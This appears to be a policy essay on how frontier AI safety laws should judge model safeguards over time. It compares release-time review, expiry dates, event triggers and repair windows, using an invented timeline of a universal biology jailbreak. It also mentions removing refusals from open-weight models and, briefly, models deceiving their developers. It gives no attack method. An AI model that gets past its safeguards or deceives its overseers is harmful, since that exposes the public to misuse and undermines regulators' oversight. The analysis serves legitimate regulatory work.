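The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. "No industry gets to police itself," one of the Act's sponsors says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including FAR.AI, had also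 asked for binding standards set by government.

Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the main weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months, and writing the standards could take much of that time. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies save time by publishing a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the American categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

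Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. OpenAI supported that idea in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Under a licensing system, a model stays off the market while the regulator decides. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises another proposed federal framework because the framework's evaluator couldn't block a release and the developer could go ahead if testing ran past a deadline. An understaffed agency would then approve models by falling behind. That might be tolerable for a hosted model, which the agency could still restrict a month later if it had the power, but a missed deadline should never count as approval to release weights.

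### Proof of imminent danger

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make it much harder to block a model. The government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's October 2026 report. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* gives the threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic said the part that would override state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

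Much depends on what "imminent" means. Suppose testers show that anyone can get past a model's biology safeguards in 10 minutes. If "imminent" means that somebody must be about to attack, the government would lose, because it has evidence about the safeguards but none about an attacker. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines the same phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it requires a catastrophic risk only to be foreseeable and material. A badly protected model could meet that definition on the day of its release.

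Export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, so it has some reason to want a court involved. A developer shouldn't lose its main product for weeks because an official misread a report. But the regulator could issue the order first, and a court could then decide within a few days whether the safeguards meet the legal standard. The developer would lose several days of business if the order was mistaken, but the public wouldn't have to wait for proof of a coming attack before being protected.

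The regulator also needs the power to order measures milder than a shutdown. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes another bill that would let regulators reduce a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on the threat. For a jailbreak that affects only biology, switching off the model's help with advanced biology would usually be enough.

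### Private certifiers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies judge developers under government supervision. Certification would be voluntary, and a developer that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from negligence and similar claims when customers misused its models. The government could authorise several certifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

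Speed is the best argument for letting private bodies decide. Ball points out that developers update some models almost weekly, and he expects government regulators to adapt too slowly. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) similarly calls private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private bodies can also pay the salaries that skilled red-teamers expect.

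Developers may choose whichever certifier requires the least of them. Ball includes protections against this "race to the bottom", and the July FRONTIER text has some too. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't carry out. It also loses the licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

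However, disasters are too rare to expose a lenient certifier. Suppose lax testing raises the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The lax certifier still has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, while winning customers from stricter rivals. Lawsuits from victims would do little to deter it either. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* reports that the July text would give licensed verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

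A regulator should identify lax certifiers before a disaster happens. It could have its own testers attack a random sample of certified models, and withdraw the licence of any certifier whose results were repeatedly too generous. It could also assign certifiers to developers at random and pay them from a common fund. Economists led by Esther Duflo tried these measures on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors. Auditors in the trial reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less.

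Random assignment would remove much of the competition that Ball wants. Certifiers could still compete for licences by developing better tests, but a developer shouldn't be able to choose its own certifier.

Ball's bargain would also stop victims from suing a certified developer for a customer's misuse. That is easier to defend while the safeguards work than after ways to get around them are widely known. A fair version would protect the developer only against claims for misuse during the time its certificate was valid, so the law would need to specify when a certificate ends.

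### A release date, an expiry date or an event

The simplest rule is to judge the safeguards once, on the day of release. This gives the developer certainty and protects it from later punishment for failing to predict a new kind of attack. But after a few months of updates, the developer may be offering a model that nobody has judged, with safeguards that attackers have had time to study.

An expiry date forces a new review even if nothing seems wrong, but somebody could break the safeguard well before then. If an approval lasts 12 months and the break happens at a random time in that period, the next review will be six months away on average.

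The approval could instead lapse when a particular event occurs, such as the publication of a universal jailbreak. This option responds fastest, but legislators have to choose the event carefully. If any universal jailbreak ended an approval, probably no model would stay approved, since skilled testers nearly always find one eventually. A better trigger would be a jailbreak that is already circulating, or one that testers find in less time than the law requires the safeguard to last.

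Under current reporting rules, a regulator wouldn't reliably learn of such an event. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws' definition of a "critical safety incident" generally requires actual harm, though it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. The July FRONTIER text lists unauthorised access to the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception by the model. A universal jailbreak that hasn't yet hurt anyone fits none of these descriptions. A law that relies on events would have to add it to the list.

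The developer's own changes can also be events. The July text counts a new fine-tuning service or the release of weights as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer in case B, which sells fine-tuning, therefore couldn't rely on an assessment made before it offered the service.

Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined". Examples include safeguards that "have become or are likely to become materially less effective" and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. A jailbreak of a competitor's model can therefore oblige a signatory to re-examine its own. In the assessment, the signatory must also consider how it expects to build and offer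 its models over the next 12 months.

This combination is sensible, but it starts a review without ending the permission to sell. The signatory decides whether it has reasonable grounds, carries out the assessment and updates the framework "without undue delay", which could mean a week or a few months. The Code's duty to hold back a model with unacceptable risks also applies only if the signatory itself finds the risks unacceptable.

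### A breach in case A, day by day

Suppose a law allows a hosted model on the market if its biology safeguards withstand 30 hours of expert attack. The model in case A withstood 40 hours, so the regulator approves it. The table shows one jailbreak under four possible rules, assuming the developer keeps the whole service running. Under the last rule, the developer has three days after a report to repair the weakness. The dates are invented.

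| Day | What happens | Judged only at release | Expires after 12 months | Lapses on publication | Three days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer releases the model | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| 100 | An attacker finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it secret | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| 110 | A researcher finds it too and reports it to the developer | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, but the three days begin |
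| 112 | Somebody posts it online | Lawful | Lawful | In breach | Lawful |
| 114 | The jailbreak still works | Lawful | Lawful | In breach | In breach |
| 115 | The developer repairs the filter | Lawful | Lawful | In breach | Lawful for now |
| 125 | Independent testers confirm the repair | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| 366 | Nobody has done a new yearly assessment | Lawful | In breach | Lawful | Lawful |

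If the law judges the safeguards only at release, the developer could ignore the researcher's report and never be in breach. The law would need a separate duty to fix the safeguards, like the duty to correct misuse in the EU ban on sexual deepfakes. A 12-month approval isn't much better, since the developer could leave the jailbreak working from day 110 until day 365.

If the decision instead lapsed as soon as a jailbreak was published, the rule would be too strict. The developer would be in breach for 13 days however quickly it worked, unless it switched off the affected functions. Anyone who disliked the company, including a competitor, could take those functions offline by posting a jailbreak. The decision would also stay in force while a jailbreak was still secret, which may be when it is most dangerous.

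The three-day rule fits this case best. The developer is in breach from the start of day 114 until it finishes the repair on day 115. It could have avoided the breach by suspending help with advanced biology. From day 115 it may operate while the testers work. If they find that a small variation of the jailbreak still succeeds, or that a new one takes less than 30 hours, the regulator can suspend the biology functions until the developer fixes them.

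The three days should start once the developer knows of the jailbreak or reasonable monitoring would have revealed it. On day 100 only the attacker knows, and it would be unfair to treat the developer as in breach if good monitoring couldn't have detected the jailbreak. But if the period started only when somebody told the developer, the developer would have a reason not to look for jailbreaks. Tests with planted breaches would help a court decide what reasonable monitoring could have caught.

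Under the Code, the developer would probably have grounds for a reassessment by day 110, because its safeguards had become materially less effective. Repairing the filter by day 115 would seem reasonably prompt. It would be much harder to say when a slower developer had broken the Code, because the Code's rule on updates sets no deadline in days.

A repair period needs a limit on repeated failures and an expiry date for the decision that the safeguard is effective. Without the limit, a developer could face a new jailbreak every month, fix each one in three days and remain within the law forever. Three jailbreaks in a year could therefore trigger a full reassessment. The expiry date is useful because a safeguard can weaken gradually, without any single event that somebody would report.

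### When nobody can take the decision back

In case C, where the developer has published the weights, expiry does very little. The regulator could tell companies that host the model to stop, but a group that already had a copy could keep using it. The European Commission's power to recall a model would have the same limit. Ball calls the solution for open models "unclear", and thought in 2025 that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed the risk they added, but that this could change.

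A regulator deciding before release has to forecast what attackers will be able to do for as long as the model is worth attacking. The forecast has to account for the falling cost of computing and for better methods and data that a worst-case test today can't include.

Falling costs alone could quickly change whether a safeguard counts as effective. Ball expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. Suppose restoring an open model's dangerous capability costs $1 million today, and that this cost also falls tenfold each year. It would be $100,000 after one year, $10,000 after two and $1,000 after three. Under the illustrative $5,000 floor from the discussion of pollution law, the model would count as safe enough for a little over two years. For the cost to stay above that floor for five years, it would have to start at $500 million.

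The real decline could be much slower, because collecting dangerous biological data takes skilled work as well as computing. It could also be sudden, if somebody published the missing data. The model's publisher should therefore have to explain how long its safety margin is supposed to last. Case C requires no forecast, since removing the model's refusals costs $200 on the first day.

The forecast can have an end date, since better vaccines and detection may eventually make the attack much less harmful. But a regulator shouldn't shorten the forecast merely because it expects somebody else to publish a similar model soon. That expectation may be wrong, and the regulator's own approval could make the other publication easier to justify.

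A refusal can safely expire even when an approval can't. The regulator could let the publisher reapply every year with new evidence, and the developer could offer the model as a hosted service in the meantime.
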